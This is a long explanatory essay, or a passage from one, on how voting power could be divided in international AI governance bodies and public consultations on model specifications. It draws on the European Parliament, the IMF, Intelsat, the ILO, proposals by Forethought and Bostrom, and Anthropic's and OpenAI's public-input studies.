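Rounding up from a base of five always gives at least six seats. The group had considered a base of six with rounding to the nearest whole number, but then 8,000 more inhabitants would have given Malta a seventh seat. Rounding can also interfere with degressive proportionality. Belgium was larger than Portugal, but the formula would have given it 19 seats to Portugal's 18, or about 571,000 people per seat compared with 591,000. For some sets of populations, no allocation of whole seats can give every larger country both at least as many seats as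 a smaller one and more people per seat. The group therefore recommended testing for degressive proportionality before rounding.

The Parliament's constitutional committee shelved the formula in April 2011. Under it, France would have gone from 74 seats to 85 and Spain from 54 to 62, while the Czech Republic and Hungary would each have dropped from 22 to 18. Grimmett recalls that only one speaker apart from the committee's rapporteur supported it, and that representatives of medium-sized countries were especially opposed. Some critics wanted a formula that would reproduce the existing seats. In its final text, the committee asked for talks on a "durable and transparent" formula and left out the original requirement that it be impartial to politics.

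Governments still had no permanent formula when they fixed the European Parliament's 720 seats for 2024–2029. They asked the Parliament to propose one by the end of 2026, according to Parltrack's *70 Amendments of Charles GOERENS related to 2023/2104(INL)*. In *Power Compromise*, Pukelsheim and Grimmett (2024) proposed another system to the Parliament, which represents both individuals and states.

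### The rules on a six-member AI council

The table applies the three main rules to the imagined council, using rounded populations for 2026. The last two columns give each member's Banzhaf share of power if it casts square-root votes. The threshold is 75% by the full formula and 73% by the simpler one.

| Member | Population (millions) | Equal votes | Square-root votes | Proportional votes | Power, 73% threshold | Power, 75% threshold |
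|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,470 | 16.7% | 38.6% | 60.0% | 34.2% | 33.3% |
| EU | 450 | 16.7% | 21.4% | 18.4% | 23.7% | 22.2% |
| United States | 343 | 16.7% | 18.7% | 14.0% | 18.4% | 22.2% |
| Japan | 123 | 16.7% | 11.2% | 5.0% | 13.2% | 11.1% |
| Kenya | 58 | 16.7% | 7.7% | 2.4% | 7.9% | 11.1% |
| Singapore | 6 | 16.7% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 0.0% |

The threshold formula is rough with so few members, as it was for the earlier three-member council. At 73%, power follows the votes fairly closely, but at 75% Singapore can never change a result, and Kenya has as much power as Japan. The supposedly more precise formula does worse here. India would have a veto at both thresholds.

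A fixed base of votes for each country might not prevent India from holding a majority. In 2011, the base of six seats per country made up about 22% of the European Parliament. If the AI council divided 22% of its votes equally and the rest by population, India would still have just over half of the votes. To limit India further, the council would need a larger base or a cap, like the one the Parliament applies to Germany.

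The EU's place in the table is also slightly too low by Penrose's reasoning. Its citizens influence their national governments, which then have to agree on an EU position. This extra step reduces each citizen's chance of deciding how the EU votes, so the EU would need somewhat more power than the square root gives it for its citizens to have equal influence.

### Do citizens make up their minds independently?

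The square-root rule depends on citizens voting independently of their compatriots. If they did, the average margin in a country of 80 million voters would be about 7,100 votes, or less than 0.01%. Real national votes are rarely that close. Gelman and colleagues found that in American and European elections, margins shrink much less as the electorate grows than they would if each voter tossed a coin.

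Even a slight common leaning among a country's citizens undermines the square root rule. If a million people voted by tossing coins, the margin would typically be about 0.1% of the vote. A shared mood that moves the margin by a few percentage points matters far more, and the number of votes it shifts is proportional to population. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (2012) derives the weights that keep a council closest to the popular vote. In a model where each country's citizens share a leaning, those weights are proportional to population. In another model, where citizens influence one another directly, the weights follow the square root of population while this influence is weak and become proportional to population above a critical strength.

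The best weights also depend on how voters in different countries influence each other. Kirsch and Toth (2021), in *Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters*, found that if this influence is weak, each country's weight should be a constant, the same for all countries, plus a term proportional to the square root of its population. If the influence is strong and pulls all countries in the same direction, any weights are equally good, because the countries tend to vote alike.

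A council could in principle measure these correlations and set its weights to match. *Reconstruction of the Probability Measure and the Coupling Parameters* (Ballesteros, Mena and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating from voting records how strongly citizens influence one another. But the computation needed for an exact estimate grows exponentially with the number of voters, and the method assumes that the strength of influence stays the same from vote to vote. A new AI council would also have no voting records to use.

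Życzkowski and Słomczyński accept that real voters' opinions are correlated, but argue that a lasting rule should assume no correlation because the correlations differ between issues and change over time. This is a reasonable defence against tailoring the weights to today's opinions, but zero correlation is also an assumption, and the evidence suggests that it is a poor one. Petróczy and Csató instead use a model in which compatriots have similar views and each government adopts its median citizen's position. Equal influence then requires each country's power, as measured by the Shapley–Shubik index, to be proportional to its population.

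### Should the weights maximise welfare?

Another possible aim, besides equal influence, is to maximize the total expected welfare of all citizens. Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, looked for the rule that does this. If people care equally strongly and opinions in different countries are independent, a country's best weight is the expected number of its citizens who agree with its vote minus the expected number who disagree. If 62% agree and 38% disagree, the difference is 24% of the population.

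Their simplest example has two countries with one citizen each and a third with three. If votes are proportional to population, the third country decides everything. But if each citizen's view is a coin toss, the third country's citizens are unanimous only a quarter of the time, and its majority outnumbers its minority by an average of 1.5 people. The best weights are therefore 1, 1 and 1.5, which let any two countries outvote the other. If citizens gain one point when they get their way and lose one when they don't, total expected welfare is 1.75 points under these weights, compared with 1.5 under proportional votes.

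For larger countries, Barberà and Jackson divide the population into blocks whose members always agree. If every block has the same size, say a million people, a larger country has more blocks and their disagreements partly cancel out, so the surplus grows roughly with the square root of population. If every country has the same number of blocks, perhaps because each has a few big parties or regions, the surplus grows in proportion to population. They found that the first case roughly justifies the weights in the Treaty of Nice, and the second roughly justifies the proportional weights in the EU's draft constitution. Which is better depends on how opinions are distributed.

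However, correlation between compatriots' interests does not always favour large countries. *Welfarist evaluations of decision rules for boards of representatives* (Beisbart and Bovens, 2007) finds that square-root weights do best for both total and equal welfare if those interests are uncorrelated. If they are identical, maximising total welfare requires proportional weights, but equalising welfare requires equal ones. All Indians would then win or lose together, as would all Singaporeans, so an Indian and a Singaporean would have the same chance of success only if their countries had the same chance.

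The square-root rule is therefore easier to defend as a political compromise between equal and proportional votes than as a calculation of what is fair. It limits the largest member's votes while still giving it more than smaller members, and founders can adopt it without agreeing on whether total or equal welfare matters more.

### Governments that do not answer to voters

All these arguments depend on a link between a government's vote and what its citizens want. If a government ignores its citizens, they have no chance of deciding the national vote, so extra votes on the council give more power only to the rulers.

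Barberà and Jackson's general theorem covers representatives who are dictators or bureaucrats. A country's best weight still depends on how much support for a proposal one can infer from its representative's vote. If the vote is unrelated to what citizens want, and they are as likely to benefit from a proposal as to lose from it, the best weight is zero, whatever the country's population.

Population alone is a weak reason to give a government more votes if its citizens cannot influence how it uses them, though no treaty is likely to say this. Elections are also an imperfect test of whether a government represents its people. An unelected government may want to protect its people from an AI accident, and an elected one may take a position on AI that its voters have never considered.

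## What happens when votes follow money, computing power or company membership?

Some organisations base votes on what each member contributes rather than on its population, because they could not work without their members' money or technology. The IMF, which lends to countries in economic crisis, has done this since 1945.

### How the IMF turns money into votes

Each IMF member commits a sum of money called its quota. This is a third meaning of the word, unrelated to exact shares or thresholds. The IMF measures quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), its own unit of account. A member gets one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of its quota, plus an equal share of the basic votes, which make up 5.5% of all votes.

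Ethiopia has an IMF quota of 300.7 million SDRs and 4,459 votes, according to Yaregal (2026) in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*. Its quota accounts for 3,007 of those votes. The other 1,452 are basic votes, which raise its share of all votes to 0.09%, compared with its 0.06% share of quotas.

The United States has 16.49% of the votes in the IMF, more than any other member (Congressional Research Service, *The International Monetary Fund*, 2025). It has about 17.4% of the quotas, so basic votes lower its voting share by nearly one percentage point. Approving a loan takes half of the votes, so the United States needs a lot of support from other members. But major policy decisions take 85%, and its share is just large enough to block them. Japan, China and Germany could also block them together, with about 17.5%.

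If basic votes made up just over 14% of the total, the United States' share would fall to 15% with its present quota, and it could no longer veto a decision by itself. But the change would need 85% of the votes, so the United States would have to agree to it.

The IMF has a formula for what each quota should be. It gives half the weight to economic output, 30% to the flow of payments in and out of the country, 15% to how much the country's receipts and capital flows vary, and 5% to its reserves. Forethought explains that the output figure is weighted 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at rates adjusted for local prices. The IMF then raises each country's score to the power of 0.95 and rescales the scores to add up to 100%. A country that scores 100 times as high as another therefore gets a calculated share only 79 times as large, which is a mild form of degressive proportionality. But the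 formula only guides negotiations, and members can leave their shares unchanged.

### Why the IMF's votes change so slowly

In 2010, IMF members agreed on a reform to shift about 6% of quotas towards underrepresented countries. It took effect in January 2016, after the US government and Congress took five years to agree, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*.

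The IMF gave the United States more power to delay the reform by linking the new quotas to an amendment on its executive board. The quotas needed consent from members holding only 70% of existing quotas, which the other members could have supplied by themselves. But the quotas could not take effect before the amendment, and the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017) shows that the amendment needed acceptance by three fifths of the members, together holding 85% of the votes. The United States could block the amendment, and therefore the quotas too.

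The next review ended in 2020 without changing any quotas. In December 2023, the members agreed to raise every quota by 50%, which left each member's share of the total the same, as T20 Brasil's *Reimagining the IMF* points out.

Even that increase has been slow. It needs consent from members with 85% of the quotas, and by late October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States had not, and without its consent the total can reach only about 82.6%.

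US law requires Congress to authorise the American part of the quota increase, and Congress left it out of the 2026 spending bill, as Lawder (2026) reported for Reuters. The IMF's board moved the deadline to May 2026 and then to 15 November, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). In mid-October, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still seeking Congress's approval, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). The board can extend the deadline by a simple majority but can't put the increase into effect that way.

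The increase would not reduce the American share or remove the veto, and both the Biden and Trump administrations asked Congress to approve it, so the delay is hard to explain as an attempt to protect American power. A member with a veto can also hold up a decision because its legislature has other priorities.

China has the most reason to complain about the slow pace. Its share of the world economy rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), but it has only 6.4% of the IMF's quotas. It has increased its contributions to the IMF and similar lenders where it could, mostly in ways that bring few or no extra votes. A country cannot gain influence at the IMF just by offering more money, because existing members must agree to raise its quota.

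Supporters of a larger Chinese share argue that it would make the IMF more legitimate and bring in more money. American opponents worry that China would use the votes against US interests. Meanwhile, China led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes. Changes to the bank's founding agreement need three quarters of the votes, so China has its own veto over them.

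An AI body that tied votes to spending on AI would face the same difficulty much sooner, because countries' shares of that spending can change a lot within a few years. If the largest members could block every revision, those whose spending grew fastest would have reason to set up a rival body.

### Intelsat's votes by investment and use

The founders of Intelsat, the satellite organisation, also gave the largest contributor the most votes, but they planned from the start to renegotiate. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements in 1964. Members invested capital and paid to use the satellites. Their votes depended on their expected use, which Intelsat first estimated from international telephone traffic.

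The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, partly because the estimate included domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, such as those to Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The founders limited later members to a combined 17% of the votes and guaranteed that the United States would never fall below 50.5%.

The United States could therefore win any simple majority vote alone, but 14 kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days, so the three countries could then meet it without European support.

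The table shows how this changed the division of Banzhaf power (the share of swings) if the European countries voted as one block and the three others as another.

| Decision in 1964 | United States (60.1%) | Europe (31.4%) | Canada, Japan and Australia (8.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Important | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Budgets, contracts and launches after 60 days | 60% | 20% | 20% |

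In the second row, the United States and Europe each have a veto. After 60 days, Europe loses its veto and has no more power than a group with about a quarter as many votes. Europe was therefore in a stronger position at the start of a negotiation than at the end. Members made most decisions unanimously, but they all knew that Europe would lose its veto if they waited.

Definitive agreements replaced the interim ones in 1973 and introduced the 40% cap on the American share. Substantive decisions needed two thirds of the weighted votes, so under that rule alone, 40% was enough to block a proposal but far from enough to pass one. Each country also had one vote in a new assembly. COMSAT, the American company that had managed the system, gave up that role over the next few years.

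The American negotiators had expected to lose influence. They believed their technological lead would shrink, and they cared most about early decisions, such as which type of satellite to build, so they traded later influence for speed and control at the start. Forethought suggests that a similar bargain could work for AI, but notes that the United States would have less reason to accept it if it expected its lead to grow. Early control may also be worth much more in AI. Later members can redesign a satellite system, but a lead in AI might let one country stop depending on the others before any renegotiation.

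### Who decides in "Intelsat for AGI"?

In January 2026, Forethought published a proposal for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The main idea, according to *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. Forethought presents the details as a tentative best guess and does not currently plan to develop them further.

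The project's nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the equity and the other eight would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning mainly that they have agreed not to train the most advanced models themselves. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among these countries and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

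Only countries would vote, and votes would be allocated by equity. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States could provide alone. The other members' votes could not change the outcome of these decisions, however much of the remaining equity they bought.

Major decisions would need more support. They include which company builds the AI, when to release a model, whether to amend the treaty, and what limits to place on the model specification. Forethought's example is a limit that prevents the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. The main text of the proposal requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders for major decisions, but the draft treaty in its appendix requires only two thirds of the votes.

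That difference could determine whether the other founders have any power. If only the founders vote, their equity adds up to 67 percentage points, of which the United States has 52, or 77.6% of the votes. Under the draft treaty, it could then make every major decision alone, including removing the limit on loyalty to a single country or amending the treaty to give itself more power.

Selling equity to other countries would dilute the American share of the votes, but selling it to companies would not, because companies cannot vote. The United States would keep its two-thirds majority until other countries had bought more than 11 of the 23 points for sale. If companies and individuals bought at least 12 points, it would never lose that majority. If the 10 points for countries in good standing also counted as votes, the American share would fall to 67.5%, just above two thirds. The United States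 would then need support from other countries once they had bought more than one point.

If "two thirds" instead means two thirds of all equity, including shares without votes, a major decision would need 66.7 points. The nine founders have 67 in total, so if only they vote and eight of them have 1.875 points each, any one founder could block a major decision. Depending on the definition, one country could therefore have complete control or all nine could each have a veto.

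### Counting the swings

The requirement for two thirds of the founders means that six of the nine must agree. With only the founders voting, the other eight have just 22.4% of the votes, so nothing can pass without the United States. A winning group therefore consists of the United States and at least five of the other eight. The number of such groups is

C(8,5) + C(8,6) + C(8,7) + C(8,8) = 56 + 28 + 8 + 1 = 93

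where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k members from n. The United States has a swing in all 93.

Each of the other eight founders has a swing only if the United States and exactly four of the remaining seven founders are in favour, which can happen in C(7,4) = 35 ways. The nine founders have 93 + (8 × 35) = 373 swings in total, so the United States has 24.9% of the Banzhaf power and each other founder has 9.4%.

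The Shapley–Shubik index is quicker to calculate here. If the founders join in a random order, the United States completes the winning group whenever at least five others have joined before it. This happens if it joins sixth, seventh, eighth or ninth, which gives it 4/9 of the power, or 44.4%. The other eight founders share the remaining 5/9 equally, or 6.9% each.

| Rule for major decisions, with only the founders voting | US Banzhaf share | US Shapley–Shubik share | Combinations that pass |
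|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of votes held by founders | 100% | 100% | 256 of 512 |
| The same, plus six founders | 24.9% | 44.4% | 93 of 512 |
| Two thirds of all equity, with equal shares for the other eight | 11.1% | 11.1% | 1 of 512 |

In the second row, the United States meets the vote requirement alone, so how the eight divide their 15 points makes no difference. New Zealand would have as much power as Japan even if it had bought far less equity.

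The two indices give the United States between about 2.7 and 6.4 times as much power as another founder. They differ for the same reason as in the ITER example. Most of the founders are close allies whose views may move together, so the Shapley–Shubik figure may be more realistic.

Any four of the eight smaller founders could block a major decision, and the eight could strengthen their position by agreeing beforehand how to vote. If they always voted together, the bloc and the United States would each have a veto and half of the power. Forethought recommends that the eight form a coalition before negotiating with the United States, though mainly to get better terms. They would have some leverage, because the United States depends on allies for important parts of the chip supply chain.

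If the treaty left the limits on the model specification to a later vote, the United States could veto them every time. If the treaty contained those limits from the start, the United States would need five other founders to remove them. The treaty would also need a rule for settling whether a decision counts as major. If a simple majority could settle that, the United States could classify a decision as ordinary and then make it alone.

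Forethought adds physical safeguards that a power index does not measure. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt its models so that using them required the agreement of any six founders, with no special position for the United States. These safeguards could matter more than the voting rule if a government ignored a vote it had lost.

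The proposal gives most of the world very little say. As a country in good standing, India would receive about 0.9% of the equity, roughly half of what New Zealand would have if the eight smaller founders held equal shares. Only countries that had invested more than 1% would sit on the board. Forethought acknowledges that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to control by one country. That defence is much stronger for the version that requires six founders, because without that requirement one country might control the project while others helped pay for it.

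### Selling votes to shareholders

Another approach would leave AGI to companies and let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) argues in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that this stays close to existing practice and relies on well-established property law. Foreign investors would also have a reason to protect a company instead of racing against it. The company's home government would still regulate it and could block an unsafe product without owning any shares.

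Bostrom's example has three classes of stock, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the first class, while the others might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with the most powerful shares going to important founders. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how much voting power can differ from the amount invested.

Suppose a company issues one million shares with one vote each, 100,000 with 10 votes each and 1,000 with 1,000 votes each. Each class then has a million votes. If each class votes as a block, the smallest class has a third of the power with less than 0.1% of the shares. If that class had 2,001 shares, its owners could outvote everyone else.

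Bostrom suggests that any single country could be limited to perhaps 20% of the shares. In this example, a country could stay well below that limit and still control the company by buying the third class of shares. The limit should therefore apply to votes.

Even 20% of the votes can bring near-total control if nobody else has a large holding. Suppose one country has 20% and 8,000 small investors have 0.01% each. If each small investor voted by coin toss, their votes in favour would make up about 40% of all votes, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point. The country could change the result whenever that share was between roughly 30% and 50%, which would be practically always. Small investors who tended to agree with each other would have more influence, but only if they voted.

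Bostrom compares how fairly influence would be distributed through investment and through a project run by the US government. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If a fraction f of people shares something equally and everyone else has none, the coefficient is 1 − f. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so the coefficient for a project they controlled equally would be about 0.96. For global share ownership it is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, so influence in proportion to shares would be slightly less unequal.

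The comparison is fair, but both figures are extremely high, and the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth. The coefficient also measures how ownership is distributed, not how often each person's vote affects the outcome. As the coin-toss example shows, a large investor's power can be far greater than its share. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and suggests that governments or charities could buy shares for them. His main reply is that they would probably have even less influence under the realistic alternatives. That seems right if the alternative is a project run by a single government, but less clear if it is an international body in which their governments have votes.

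### Seats for companies alongside governments

An AI body can also include companies without selling them votes. At the annual conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency that sets labour standards, each member country has long had two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate. Governments therefore have half the votes, and employers and workers have a quarter each.

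If each of the three groups always voted as a block, governments would need one of the other two to pass anything. Employers and workers together would have only half of the votes, which is not a majority. Governments would therefore have 60% of the Banzhaf power and the other two groups 20% each, as in the earlier council with 50, 49 and 1 votes. Raising the threshold to two thirds, which the ILO requires for adopting a convention, would not change these figures, because governments and one other group together have three quarters of the votes.

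In practice, ILO delegates vote individually, and governments often disagree with one another. If governments voted independently by coin toss while employers and workers each voted as a block, government votes would split almost evenly. Employers and workers could then each change the result about half of the time, compared with a quarter of the time when governments vote together.

An AI council might give governments half of the votes, AI developers a quarter and the public a quarter. A few large developers could probably agree on a common position more easily than dozens of governments could. The developers would then have more influence than they would if each of the three groups voted as a bloc. The public's representatives would gain as much only if they were as well organised.

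An important advantage of the ILO's fixed proportions is that a country's employers have only one delegate, however many companies the country has. In an AI body without fixed proportions, companies could outnumber everyone else if enough of them joined.

Industry bodies often sell board seats, as the Agentic AI Foundation does for $350,000 each. A flat price gives a company worth a trillion dollars the same seat as one worth a billion. But it excludes anyone who can't pay, and the sum is trivial for a leading AI company.

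If the foundation's eight original top-tier members were the whole board and decided by simple majority, five of them could pass any motion. Those five seats would have cost $1.75 million in total. Companies under common ownership could also buy several seats, so any organization that sells seats should count such companies as a single member.

Paid seats are easier to defend in a body that maintains shared software than in one that makes rules for the public. The member companies pay for the work and use the results, and because the software is open source, a member that loses a vote can copy it and continue separately. People affected by a safety rule can't opt out of it in this way. If companies paid for seats on a body that decided how carefully they must test their own models, they would be buying influence over risks to other people.

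### What would votes based on computing power reward?

An AI body might base votes on computing power because training advanced models requires so much of it. Extra votes would give the owners of the most advanced chips a reason to join.

Computing power is also easier to measure than exposure to harm. Inspectors can count chips, and large data centres use a lot of electricity. If votes depended on declared capacity, members would have a reason to reveal data centres they might otherwise hide, which would help the body monitor them. Voting weights could also adjust automatically as capacity changed, without the years of negotiation that the IMF needs.

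The same automatic updating would reward members for buying more chips. Suppose three members have 48, 32 and 20 units of computing power, with one vote per unit, and decide by simple majority. Any two can outvote the third, so all three have equal power. If the first member adds five units, it has 53 of 105 votes and can decide everything alone. Increasing its computing power by about 10% has raised its share of the voting power from a third to 100%.

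The other members could end the first member's control by adding a single unit between them, since 53 of 106 votes is not a majority. The first member would then have reason to add more, so a body meant to slow an AI race could give its members a new reason to compete.

Members that agreed to limit their computing power could also lose voting share. If the council cut every member's computing power by the same percentage, their shares would stay the same. But a limit of 30 units per member would leave the first member with fewer than half of the votes. With 53 of the 105 votes, that member could reject the limit alone, and keeping its majority would be an extra reason to do so.

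It is also unclear whose computing power should count. An American company may own chips in a Malaysian data centre and rent them to a customer in a third country. Counting by location would favour countries that host data centres, while counting by ownership would favour those where the large companies are based. Intelsat's rules on long-distance calls show that such definitions can shift votes towards the member with the most bargaining power.

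Founders could remove the incentive to buy chips by basing votes permanently on capacity at a date before negotiations began. However, those weights would soon be out of date, and members whose capacity had grown since would have the same complaint as China at the IMF. A cap like Intelsat's would limit the largest member's votes but still reward members below the cap for expanding. Basing votes on the square root of computing power would reduce that reward, but Penrose's argument for square-root weights would not justify doing so, because it concerns citizens' influence on their country's vote.

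Computing power seems more suitable for deciding who has to follow a rule than who gets to make it. Forethought's proposal uses it this way, requiring members to get the project's approval and accept oversight before training any model with more than 10²⁷ calculations. A country that built more data centres would come under closer supervision without gaining any votes.

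## How should people be weighted when the public helps write a model specification?

A developer that consults the public about a model specification has no fixed membership to divide votes among. It has to choose whom to ask, how to count their answers and which results to adopt, and each choice gives some people more influence than others. Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of how they did this.

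### How Anthropic and OpenAI counted people

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults helped write rules for an Anthropic chatbot in 2023. The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company's tools did not cover. The researchers also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, in effect giving them a weight of zero, because a pilot study without this filter had produced poor data.

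Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants had to cast 30 votes before adding any. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275. For example, they rejected a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to do so. That reason would be weaker today, because many AI agents can send messages.

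The researchers ranked the 275 statements by how much different opinion groups agreed with them. They took statements from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. This produced a list of 75 principles (Anthropic, 2023). About half of its concepts also appeared in Anthropic's version, but the public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

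Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one with the public's principles and one with Anthropic's. The model with the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. The two did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found them similarly helpful. The model with Anthropic's principles scored slightly higher on harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

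A representative sample wrote the public model's principles, but the model's answers to political questions matched Americans' opinions less closely, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's principles favoured impartiality, so the model declined to give an opinion more often. Counting people fairly does not guarantee a model that shares their views, and these participants may not have wanted such a model.

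OpenAI's 2025 survey covered more countries but gave participants less control. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI's earlier pilot studies were about the same size and did not yet reflect broad perspectives, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

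Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI chose the prompts, generated three of the answers to express different opinions, and took the fourth from its GPT-4o model. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's model specification. Its rankings agreed with those of participants about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

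The 80% figure is an average, so it could mean that every participant disagreed with the Model Spec a fifth of the time or that a fifth of them always disagreed with it. OpenAI also warns that it had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, which probably affected how the model interpreted the rules.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. A reasoning model suggested changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. Separately, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. Unlike the automated method, the researcher noticed that participants wanted models to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

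Staff then decided what to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. There was substantial support for loosening its limits on political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale targeted persuasion. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI put that off to do more research first.

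OpenAI's participants had no formal voting power, because the company could adopt or reject any proposal whatever they answered, but they could still persuade it. Anthropic's participants had power over the text because a formula turned their votes into principles, although the researchers chose the formula and the model was experimental.

In 2026, developers have mostly gathered opinions and comments instead of votes on principles. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) list several Claude models as co-authors alongside Anthropic staff and thank outside reviewers. At OpenAI, public feedback is one of several sources of changes to the Model Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final text (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In September, Microsoft AI opened a public consultation on a draft code of conduct for its models (*Humanist AI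 in practice*, 2026). The people counted in such a consultation are usually those with the time and motivation to reply.

### Reweighting a sample and what it costs

If a sample contains too many people from one group, researchers can correct this by reweighting. Each participant's weight is their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the sample.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 participants come from a region with 20% of the population. Each of them gets a weight of 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and each of the other 300 gets 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67. If 70% of people in the region and 40% of people elsewhere support a rule, the unweighted survey shows 61% support. Reweighting lowers that to 46%, which is no longer a majority.

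The cost is a less precise result, because most of the information about 80% of the population now comes from 300 people. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision:

(sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² ÷ (700 × 0.286² + 300 × 2.667²) ≈ 457

Reweighting increases the margin of error for a result near 50% from about 3.1 to 4.6 percentage points. The larger margin is usually worth accepting. In this example, reweighting makes the estimate more accurate on average whenever opinion in the region differs from opinion elsewhere by more than about 3.5 points.

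A large survey can lose much more precision to weighting and still be useful. In late 2025, Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI, aiming for about 1,000 people in most states regardless of population. It then reweighted the answers to match the census. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points. Anthropic reports 0.6, which implies an effective sample of about 27,000. In return, it could report results for small states as well as for the country.

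However, weighting can't supply the opinions of people the sample left out. If OpenAI had given its Indian participants more weight, English-speaking Indians would have stood in for hundreds of millions who don't read English. The result would have looked more representative of India without containing any new information about those people.

### Users, the world or the people affected

Reweighting also requires a target population. The most obvious candidates are the model's users, the people its behaviour affects, and everyone in the world.

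A developer can reach users easily, but it has to decide whether someone who uses the model for hours a day should count for more than someone who uses it once a month. Users can differ from the rest of the public. In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of people who did not use AI at all. On other questions, it would hardly matter whether the developer chose to represent users or the whole public. Among the 6% of Americans who used AI daily both at work and at home, 74% wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of the whole public.

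The world's population is the natural target for a company like OpenAI, whose stated mission is to benefit all of humanity. The United States' share of respondents in OpenAI's survey was about eight times its share of the world's population. Correcting for that alone would have cut a sample of 1,000 to an effective sample of about 720, and correcting for the other countries as well would have cut it further.

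The case for counting the people affected is clearest for political persuasion. OpenAI's participants judged answers much as the person asking for them would, but when a model writes a message tailored to a particular voter, most of the risk falls on that voter. OpenAI acknowledges that its survey measured individual preferences on specific prompts and did not necessarily capture wider social effects. Its refusal to follow participants on this question is therefore easier to defend, although the company still judged the interests of the people affected without asking them.

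A developer could use different target populations for different rules. The Model Spec already separates defaults that users can change, such as tone, from hard rules that they can't. Most of the hard rules exist to prevent serious harm, often to people outside the conversation. It seems reasonable to ask users about the defaults and a sample of the wider population about the hard rules.

### Agreement across opinion groups

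Anthropic's researchers selected statements using Polis's group-informed consensus, which they call group-aware consensus, rather than simply adopting those with the most support. This measure gives statements higher scores when people who usually disagree agree on them.

Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map, so that people who voted alike are close together. A clustering algorithm then divides the map into opinion groups, of which there were two in Anthropic's case. A statement's score is the share of the first group that agrees with it, multiplied by the share of the second group that agrees, and so on for any other groups. This is the probability that people picked at random, one from each group, would all agree with the statement.

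The table compares two statements put to a group of 900 people and a group of 100.

| | Support in the group of 900 | Support in the group of 100 | Total supporters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 90% | 20% | 830 | 0.18 |
| Statement Y | 60% | 60% | 600 | 0.36 |

Statement Y scores twice as high, although 230 fewer people support it. Adding one supporter in the small group would raise Y's score nine times as much as adding one in the large group. The rule resembles giving countries of unequal size equal votes, and it also gives a veto to any group that rejects a statement completely.

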